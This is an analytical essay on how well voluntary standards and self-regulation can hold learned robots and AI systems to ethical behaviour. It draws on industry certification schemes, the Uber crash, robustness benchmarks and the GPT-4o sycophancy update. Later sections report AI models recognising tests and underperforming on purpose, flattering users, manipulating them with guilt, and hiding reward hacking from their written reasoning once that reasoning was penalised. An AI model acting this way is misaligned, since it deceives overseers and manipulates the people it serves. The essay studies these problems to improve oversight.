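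TRUSTe's clients also seem to have got worse as the scheme grew. None of its 28 certified sites from January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 from January 2006 did. This comparison is rough because Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and judged the early clients by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, writing that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the scheme still attracted untrustworthy sites. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for other things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But most visitors probably took the seal as a sign that the site was generally trustworthy, and if so, it misled them. Edelman also disclosed that he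 sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Robot makers could have the same motive. The company that expects the most complaints that its robot manipulates lonely people may also be the most eager to put an ethics mark on the packaging.

### Whether members behave differently

A scheme that attracts bad performers could still do a lot of good by improving them, but Responsible Care apparently didn't. King and Lenox found no evidence that its members reduced their emissions faster than other companies, and in the simpler comparisons members improved more slowly.

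The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a method that removes fixed differences between companies. This method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme failed to speed up its members than that it slowed them down.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, cut their emissions faster than before, possibly because public pressure shifted to them. Members continued at about the same rate. A company could therefore have joined the programme, cut its pollution a great deal and truthfully said so, even though the programme had made no difference to it. Similarly, a robot maker that reports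 fewer complaints after adopting a standard has not shown that the standard caused the drop.

The study covers only emissions, so members may have done better on things it did not measure, such as preventing accidents or helping their suppliers. Still, its results fit two familiar worries about self-regulation, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls moral hazard and free riding. Moral hazard here means that members make less effort when nobody can see what they do. Free riding means that a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

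Codes might work better through the engineers who build products, as Winfield hopes. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested a small part of this idea with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer, then chose what to do in 11 awkward situations. One was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test.

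The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to read a short version of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which they described as the backbone of the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 questions, among either students or professionals.

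This study is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The choices were hypothetical, participants spent little time with the code, and the control group also heard that ethics mattered. The study was also too small to rule out modest effects. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. That difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for asking 11 questions. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

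None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. Those 19 may have cared more about ethics to begin with. But a design team might well benefit more from reading about a robot that hurt somebody than from reading another list of principles.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

The US has relied heavily on voluntary reports for driverless cars. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, such as how a car detects objects, what it does when something fails, and what data it records. Developers did not have to file a report, and those that did decided how much to write. NHTSA published no evaluation of the reports it received.

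On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

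The system determined that a crash was imminent only when it was too late to avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation and relied on a human operator to step in. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The operator, distracted by her phone, looked back at the road about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

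The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually drives well. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

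A serious self-assessment would have had to address problems like these. But by the time of the accident report in late 2019, only 16 developers had filed one, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* gives a later count of 23 out of 66 permit holders, about a third. Ensar Becic of the NTSB told the outlet that some assessments were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures".

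The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and check whether each plan had appropriate safeguards. NHTSA (2020) declined, writing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection for things that are hard to measure, such as how well a car recognises pedestrians, but it is much less convincing for whether a company watches its operators for signs of distraction, which an inspector could check in an afternoon.

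After the fatal crash, Uber created an independent safety department, made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests, and installed cameras that alerted operators and their supervisors when an operator looked away. Many of the organisational changes came from an outside review that Uber commissioned. None of the changes required new technology, and Uber could have made most of them before the crash.

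Self-assessments still appear to be voluntary in 2026. NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme, AV STEP, in January 2025 but withdrew it on 25 June 2026, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter *The On-Ramp* (2026). In its withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited the comments it had received and its progress on other initiatives. That year NHTSA also began updating its 2017 guidance and developing standards for how well automated vehicles must perform. The law firm Sidley describes the work on performance measures as a long-term project that would start by asking the public how to assess these vehicles. NHTSA was therefore still working on the problem it had given six years earlier as its reason for not requiring reports.

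NHTSA also wrote to developers in July 2026 about automated vehicles that drive into emergency scenes or block ambulances. It called such vehicles a danger to the public and threatened to use its enforcement powers. But the letter set no performance standard, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out, and NHTSA asked developers to bring their own solutions to a meeting. A House of Representatives bill that would change the agency's powers, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), went to committee in February.

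Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about their models, covering safety testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

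Companies scored particularly badly on protecting their model weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this is too high for 11 zeros and no full marks. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report problems.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments required publication. Companies can also have good reason not to publish details about security. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that made any.

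Vague promises made scoring harder. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what that involved. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments, partly because of wording like this. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from detection.

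It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but they probably would have done so anyway, because it helps sell the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. That may be because the forum helps its members keep their promises, or because it attracts companies that already did more safety work. The White House set up no system for monitoring progress. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

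### When a company decides whether a rule applies

New York City has made bias audits compulsory for employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selected 40% of men and 30% of women, for instance, the women's impact ratio would be 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits that go beyond the required minimum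 and also examine how the company manages the tool and assesses its risks. It argues that statistics alone can miss discrimination.

But an employer can avoid all of this if it decides that its tool is not covered. The law applies only to tools whose output an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single factor, or lets the score override other conclusions.

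Suppose a company uses software to score 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the applications of the top 50. The company might say that the score was only one of several factors and that the recruiter made the decisions. It would then commission no audit, publish nothing and notify nobody. The 950 people whose applications no human read might disagree, but they would probably never learn of the score.

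The city can't identify offenders by looking for missing audits, because companies that don't use such software have no audits on their websites either. It would have to ask companies how they choose staff, or wait for complaints from applicants who have little reason to suspect anything. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise after that. A company that is unsure whether the law applies to it has little to lose at first by deciding that it doesn't.

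A similar law for robots could have the same weakness. If it required an ethical risk assessment only for robots that "substantially influence" their users, the maker of the pill-reminding robot could argue that the robot just reminds people and leaves the decision to them.

### What the better schemes have in common

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in the US nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for the companies that run power plants. King and Lenox report that the scholar Joseph Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO could turn to the government's nuclear regulator when a member resisted. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

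BBBOnLine had no such regulator behind it, but it checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did. It required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in Edelman's sample failed the tests. About seven would have failed at the rate for ordinary sites, so the difference could be due to chance. Thorough checking limited the scheme's size. Edelman reports that BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

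| Scheme | Who checked | Penalty for falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| TRUSTe | The certifier, mostly using self-assessments | Loss of the seal, twice in ten years | Certified sites failed tests more often |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The certifier, in more detail | Loss of the seal | Fewer failures, possibly by chance |
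| Vehicle self-assessments | Nobody | None | About a third of California permit holders filed |
| White House commitments | Nobody | None | Average score of 53% for public evidence |
| INPO | The industry body, backed by a regulator | Regulatory action, including shutdown | Rees judged it highly successful |

Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King partly credits his research with Lenox for improving the programme, citing a federal government report. He writes that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear,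 impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and that they give members a forum for revising the rules.

This fits the table, but six schemes are not enough to show which of these features matters most. INPO had outside pressure, close inspection and a real threat of punishment all at once. It also oversaw few companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that might tempt a toymaker to cut corners. An ethics scheme for robots could copy INPO's inspections and still fail because it had hundreds of members and no regulator behind it.

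Selection makes good results, as well as bad ones, hard to interpret. A strict certifier may have trustworthy clients because it improves them or because it rejects untrustworthy companies. A daughter choosing a robot for her mother only needs to know that the certified robots are better, but a government that wants the whole industry to improve also needs to know why, because rejected makers can go on selling their robots without a certificate.

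Comparisons between industries have a similar problem. According to Jennifer Nash, who has compared trade association codes, associations tend to impose them on members when the public already sees the industry as dangerous or untrustworthy. Companies in these industries start with worse records but are also under more pressure to improve, with or without a code. A robot industry that the public still likes might have fewer problems to hide, but also less reason to work at improving.

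King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know what its members do. They could measure Responsible Care only because US law required all chemical plants, whether or not they had joined the programme, to report their toxic emissions every year. They doubt that anyone could do the same in many other industries. Robot makers file no comparable yearly reports on how often their products deceive, pressure or upset people at home, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the study for BS 8611 would need another way to measure the harm.

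## What do these standards assume about how predictable a system is?

Suppose the maker of the pill-reminding robot follows a standard honestly and in full. Its team lists the hazards, tries the robot out with users, fixes what goes wrong and files the results. All this protects the woman in the flat only if it says something about what the robot will do there next year. For a lathe it usually does. For a learned system that depends on at least five assumptions:

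| Assumption | Where a standard relies on it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can list the hazards before release | The hazard table in BS 8611; the threats and controls in IEEE 7000 | Updates and continued learning |
| The system in use is the system that testers examined | Verification and validation in BS 8611; product certificates such as CertifAIEd | Updates and continued learning |
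| Tests resemble use | User trials in BS 8611; the test thresholds that teams set under IEEE 7000 | All learned systems |
| A fault leads back to something a designer can correct | BS 8611's preference for inherently ethical design; IEEE 7000's Value Register | All learned systems |
| Explanations and logs report real causes | IEEE 7001's definition of transparency, and its higher levels for users and investigators | All learned systems, especially those that explain themselves in fluent language |

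The drafters of BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 knew about some of these problems, but the standards still use a basic method developed for machines that do not change. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed standards in several industries and found that most "say little, if anything" about autonomy and uncertainty.

Listing hazards in advance is hard even when a system doesn't learn. The toy Purrble runs on little more than a counter, yet its hazards depended on the family that bought it. Learning adds behaviour that no designer chose, such as a robot mentioning the worried daughter every morning. A team can at least study a fixed model for as long as it likes. An update can make the hazard list out of date overnight, and if robots keep learning, each would eventually need its own list. A team can learn from BS 8611's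 2016 entry on self-learning systems that exceed their remits that it should expect unlisted hazards, but not how to identify them.

### The verification and opacity arguments

In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka gave two reasons why engineers largely regarded machine learning as impossible to verify for safety-critical uses.

The verification argument is that current methods typically assume a system "will never change its behaviour". A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so earlier verification is likely to be invalid once it has learned something. The opacity argument concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. It is "more or less impossible" to examine a trained network's internal structure to see why it makes a particular decision.

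The verification argument is strongest against systems that keep learning after they are tested. Suppose testers confirm in March that the robot never mentions its user's daughter when it reminds the user to take her pills. In April the robot learns that mentioning the daughter gets the user to take them. The March result was correct, but it no longer describes how the robot behaves. An update can also change the robot's behavior overnight, but the developer knows the date and can test again. The argument does not apply to a model that stays fixed after training, although people often call that a system that learns too.

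Some checks made before a robot learns remain valid afterwards. If a hand-written controller caps the force of the robot's arm, and the learned part cannot alter that controller, the cap holds whatever the robot learns. Winfield and Jirotka themselves thought that verifying systems that learn might be tractable.

All learned systems are opaque, including fixed models. Researchers can now identify some of what happens inside neural networks, but not reliably enough to determine the pill robot's policy on nagging by inspecting its network, so an assessor still depends mostly on tests.

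Winfield and Jirotka suggested avoiding neural networks where opacity matters. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe this choice as a compromise, because systems whose programmers write out the rules and goals are often easier to understand and verify, while machine learning typically scales better. One of their cases, a robot-assisted triage system for hospital emergency departments called DAISY, applies rules that clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion. Hand-written rules seem right for triage, but they are less realistic for a home robot that has to understand an elderly woman's speech and find a pill box in poor light, because they have never worked well for either task.

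Winfield and Jirotka's 2018 argument is partly out of date. They wrote that existing safety-critical systems did not include AI, but driverless taxis that use neural networks now carry paying passengers. The underlying problem persists, and Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 specialists, write that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Companies have deployed these systems anyway, relying heavily on testing.

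### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the robot's maker runs 3,000 test conversations and none of them upsets the user. Assume for now that the conversations are independent and that the maker drew them at random from the kind the robot will have in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the maker can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

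If the robots on sale hold 100,000 conversations a day between them, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests without a failure cannot show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the maker would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Small trials show much less. The earlier example of informed consent required 18 of 20 first-time users to name who receives recordings of their speech. If exactly 18 succeed, the true share among all such users could be as low as about 72%, at the same level of confidence. Even if all 20 succeed, it could be as low as about 86%.

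The tests also have to be independent. If 30 volunteers each hold 100 conversations, and what upsets people depends mostly on who they are, the maker has run closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000. Testing is even harder because psychological harm often builds up. Mentioning the daughter once probably does no damage, but mentioning her on 90 mornings might. A proper test would follow one user for three months, and 3,000 such tests would take a total of 750 years of use.

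So far the calculation has taken for granted that testing and use are alike. There is a standard way to measure how different they are. Take the joint distribution of the robot's inputs and outputs, meaning how likely each combination of situation and response is, once for the tests and once for real use. The total variation distance between the two, d, is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any single event. A failure is one such event, so it follows directly that:

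failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + d

If the tests support a limit of 0.1% and d is 1%, the limit in use is 1.1%, or about 1,100 failures a day. So a change that affects only one conversation in a hundred could raise the limit elevenfold, and the maker might well not notice the change.

The possible causes of a change in d depend on the kind of system. With a fixed model, the probabilities of each response to a given situation stay the same, so d reflects only differences in the situations, such as unfamiliar accents or a user who is grieving. After an update, the responses can change even if the users are the same, and d could in principle reach 1. Under continued learning, the responses and the situations can change together, because people talk differently to a robot that has started to nag them.

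Without a bound on d, the inequality implies only that the failure rate is at most 100%, so the old test guarantees nothing about the new situation. The maker may still have good reason to think that little has changed, for example if an update only fixes the clock. But that reason comes from knowing what the update did, not from the 3,000 clean tests. The maker also can't simply measure d for anything as varied as conversation in people's homes.

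The inequality describes the worst case, in which every difference between testing and use causes a failure. Real changes usually cause fewer failures than that, though some cause surprisingly many.

### The same robot model in a slightly different scene

Robot arms are convenient for studying this, because researchers can freeze a model and change one thing at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, did so with ten models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models performed well on LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks such as picking up groceries. Fei and colleagues then varied seven things, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the lighting. These are the success rates, in percent, for three of the models:

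| Model | Original scene | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |

These models were fixed, so the system in use was the same one that had done so well on the benchmark. Only the conditions differed between the tests and use. If one buyer in ten mounted the camera differently, for instance, OpenVLA-OFT's overall failure rate would more than double, from 2.9% to about 6.6%. That is still well below the worst case for a d of 10%, which is 12.9%.

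The results for reworded instructions look fairly good, but Fei and colleagues were suspicious of them. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success rate fell significantly on only one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the long ones. On another group, it did about as well as it had with instructions. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped to nearly zero, and it still tended to go for the original object.

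A model could score over 97% on a test of following instructions while largely ignoring them, because it could usually infer the task from the scene. Similarly, if the morning pills were on the left in every test, the pill robot could pass by learning to fetch whatever was on the left. Its user would discover the problem when a nurse rearranged the shelf and the robot fetched the wrong pills.

Models have improved since then. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, which scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for a newer model, which also scored 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 6.6% for π0 a year earlier.

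The progress is uneven, however. The ΔWAM model succeeded only 60.9% of the time when the camera changed, and ABot-M0 succeeded 65.67% of the time. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate did not drop when researchers reworded its instructions but fell to 9.8% with a different camera view. An auditor therefore can't assume that a robot that handles one kind of change will handle another, and an average over seven kinds of change can hide a very poor result on one of them.

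All these tests took place in simulation, and a maker can reduce the problem by training on many camera positions. Developers can now train for the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, but a real flat will also differ from the laboratory in ways nobody has anticipated. Simulation also leaves things out. In another case in Farrell and colleagues' report, on a robot arm for grasping space debris, some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

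A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests, but training might produce similar behaviour in a robot without its developers intending it.

### An update that users liked

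On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Its replies now flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

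OpenAI had tested the update quite thoroughly. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were positive.

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, so a hazard list might well have included it, but none of the evaluations that could have delayed the launch measured it. Listing a hazard does little good unless somebody turns it into a test that can stop a release. IEEE 7000's testable requirements are supposed to force that step.

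The trial had real people using the real product, which is about as close to actual use as a test can get. It failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The statistics above have a similar limitation, since they only cover what the maker counts as a failure. If the pill robot's maker measured success by how many pills people took, guilt-tripping people into taking them would count as an improvement.

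OpenAI also found that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A team that works through a hazard table one row at a time, or approves updates one change at a time, could easily miss a problem that appears only in combination.

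The timing would be at least as worrying for a firm that rents its model. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. If the supplier of the pill robot's language model did the same, the maker's risk assessment, user trials and any certificate would all describe the robot as it was before the update, and the maker might first hear about the change from a customer's family.

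The episode also shows that a firm can restore the previous version of its software in a day, which was impossible with PIP breast implants. But OpenAI noticed the problem over a weekend with hundreds of millions of people using the product. A firm with 500 robots in private flats would have far fewer complaints to learn from, so it would need some way of monitoring the robots.

### Finding something to correct

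BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 both rely on a team being able to tell which part of a design caused a harm. Otherwise, the team cannot redesign the robot or trace the harm back through the Value Register. In the fictional case of Rose's care robot, which failed to call for help, investigators traced the failure to disinfectant on its sensors and a lost connection, which showed them what to repair.

Robots that combine several learned parts make this harder. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that a failure may not have a single origin, because an early error changes the inputs to every later stage. They give the example of the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then pulled the car over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over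 after a collision is often sensible, so it is hard to say which of the two was at fault.

Engineers could at least identify two stages there and work on both. Some newer robots use one large model that goes almost directly from camera images to movements, so engineers can't trace a fault to a separate stage. Fei and colleagues showed by experiment that their models relied on memorised positions of objects, but nobody could remove that reliance directly, as an engineer could delete a faulty rule.

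The usual remedy is to train the model again on better examples. This might well work, but it changes the whole model, so the maker can't be sure its old tests still apply. A maker that retrains its robot to stop guilt-tripping people, for example, should probably check that it can still recognise a pill box. By contrast, an engineer who lengthens a hand-coded delay between reminders from 15 minutes to 30 has a fairly good idea of what else will change.

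A maker can sometimes fix a problem without understanding it, as OpenAI did when it restored its old model while still working out what had gone wrong. This requires a good earlier version, which the maker of a robot that keeps learning may not have. Resetting the robot would remove the guilt-tripping along with everything useful it had learned about its owner, and the robot might then learn to guilt-trip again.

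Winfield and Jirotka thought that keeping records in an ethical black box would make it much easier to discover why a robot made a decision, though they were careful not to promise that it always would. A complete record of a neural network's internal state would be an enormous list of numbers. In their account of the draft of IEEE 7001, Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that transparency might be very difficult to design into neural networks and systems that learn continually.

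### When the reasons leave something out

Modern language models may offer a way around this difficulty, because many of them write out their reasoning in words before they answer. A robot could save this text, and its maker could claim to record the reasons for its decisions, as the draft of IEEE 7001 requires at level 4 for accident investigators. Under the draft's definition of transparency, the text qualifies only if it reflects what actually drives the robot's behaviour.

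Google accidentally produced some evidence on this. In October 2026 Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report:

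| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model seems to have taken more shortcuts than before, though anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was improving a great deal. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

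The pill robot's maker could make this mistake with good intentions. It might notice the robot reasoning about how to make its user feel guilty, and train it not to write such things. The robot could then stop writing about guilt but still try to make the user feel guilty. The log would look cleaner but be less useful to an investigator. Google gives this danger as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor who sees a log with no signs of trouble should therefore ask how the developer trained the model, because the log won't contain that information.

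This was one small run and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. Even at the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the written reasoning. Such reasoning is worth recording, but the absence of something from it isn't strong evidence that it did not happen.

Investigators sometimes need to know why a robot did something, so judging it only by its behavior isn't always enough. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record with one that speeds because this looks like the best way to avoid an accident. Both cars might be going the same speed, but the repair would be completely different.

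Questions about the future are harder still to answer. Winfield and colleagues wanted users to be able to ask a care robot, "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" The answers would help users learn to predict the robot, which is especially valuable for someone who finds robots unsettling. A robot with hand-written rules can take the answer from those rules, but one that has learned its behaviour has to predict what it would do, and it may be wrong. Even a correct answer can become outdated. If the robot tells a user that it would remind her twice, and an overnight update makes it remind her five times, she now has a false idea of how it behaves and no reason to ask again.

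### How much predictability is enough?

Defenders of the standards can reply that the five assumptions don't have to hold perfectly. A fixed model is stable, so if a robot upsets someone in Leeds, engineers can try the same situation on an identical copy in the laboratory. If the robots also hold three million independent conversations in use without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate falls to about one in a million, for as long as people keep using the robot in much the same way. Strictly speaking, replacing the model resets that count to zero.

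The drawback of stability is that every copy shares the same flaws. A model that manipulates people could do so in every flat that has the robot, whereas a manipulative human carer can hurt only so many clients. Freezing the model also leaves known faults in place, so few makers will want to do it for long.

Another reply is that society already licenses people, who are not predictable either. Fisher and colleagues note that guilds were certifying craftsmen in the 12th century. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes and covers a tiny fraction of the situations a driver will face. BS 8611's comparison between a robot and a human operator follows similar reasoning.

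This is a good argument against demanding perfect predictability, but a weaker one for trusting short tests. A driving examiner knows from long experience that someone who drives well in one car will probably manage in another. That reasoning can fail badly for robots. In the LIBERO-Plus results, some could hardly do a familiar task after the camera moved. Drivers also fear losing their licences, and a supplier can't replace a driver overnight and keep the same licence. Comparing robots with humans also requires a figure for the humans, and nobody seems to know how often human carers guilt-trip the people they look after.

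Engineers can often guarantee limits on what a robot does without predicting what it will choose. Winfield and Jirotka note that explicit constraints on an AI system's actions are well suited to verification. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a separate program checked the distance between a moving robot and a human worker, using limits from standards for robots that work alongside people. The check did not depend on why the robot was moving. In the space debris project, similar monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced.

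Such limits can remain in force through updates and continued learning if they are outside the learned part and no update changes them. They still depend on working sensors. If disinfectant has left the robot's sensors unable to detect the room accurately, a program that checks its distance from people may allow a movement that causes a collision.

The pill robot's maker could set hard limits on much of what the robot does. It could cap the arm's force and the number of reminders per day, fix the list of people the robot may message, and block speech recordings from leaving the flat without consent. These limits would prevent much of the nagging and some of the threats to privacy.

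Guilt is harder, because no sensor measures it. The maker could ban the word "daughter" from reminders, but a robot that had learned how well guilt works might say that somebody would be heartbroken. A second learned model could screen each sentence for emotional pressure and would probably catch a lot, but the maker would then have to ask how closely that model's tests resembled actual use. Or the maker could restrict the robot to a few dozen reminders that people had written and checked. This would be much safer, but the robot would lose most of what it had learned about talking to its owner.

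## Can a standard bind a developer when behaviour is learned?

Suppose the maker of the pill-reminding robot lets it learn how to talk to its owner instead of giving it a fixed script. A standard can still place three kinds of duty on the maker, and learning affects them very differently. The standard can require the maker to take certain steps, such as asking older people what worries them about the robot. It can require evidence that the robot has some property on the day it goes on sale, such as not using guilt to get people to take their pills. Or it can require the maker to keep the robot that way for as long as people use it.

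| Duty | Example for the pill robot | What learning changes | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out steps | Interview 20 users and list the ethical hazards | Nothing | Staff, time and records |
| Show a property at release | The robot uses guilt in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 | The evidence supports only a probability | Tests that resemble use |
| Keep the property in use | The same limit holds two years later | The behaviour can change after the tests | Information from homes, and the power to change or stop the robot |

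### Steps, evidence and upkeep

Most of BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 consists of steps for the developer to carry out, such as holding interviews. What a robot learns later doesn't change whether the developer took those steps, so learning does little to weaken the standards' ability to bind a developer that has agreed to follow them. But the steps alone don't protect the robot's owner much. A firm could hold every interview, list guilt as a hazard, and still sell a robot that uses guilt on its owner.

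No maker of a learned system can show that its robot will never use guilt. A standard that required such proof would mostly attract makers who are careless about what they sign. A standard can instead require makers to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the robot uses guilt no more often than a set limit. For the limit in the table, the robot could pass by completing 3,000 realistic conversations without a failure.

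A maker could abuse such a limit by repeating the test. A robot that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing, but if the maker runs the test ten times, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. Honest makers will want to repeat the test too, because a robot that fails a tenth as often would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. The standard therefore has to require makers to report every run.

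To ensure that its robots keep a required property while in use, the maker has to monitor their behaviour and be able to correct it. It can lose both abilities if the owner disconnects the WiFi, the supplier of the language model ends the contract, or the maker goes bankrupt. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because the obvious way to learn how a robot talks to a woman in her flat is to listen to her. The robot could instead count suspicious sentences and send only the total, but then the maker has to trust the part of the robot that counts them.

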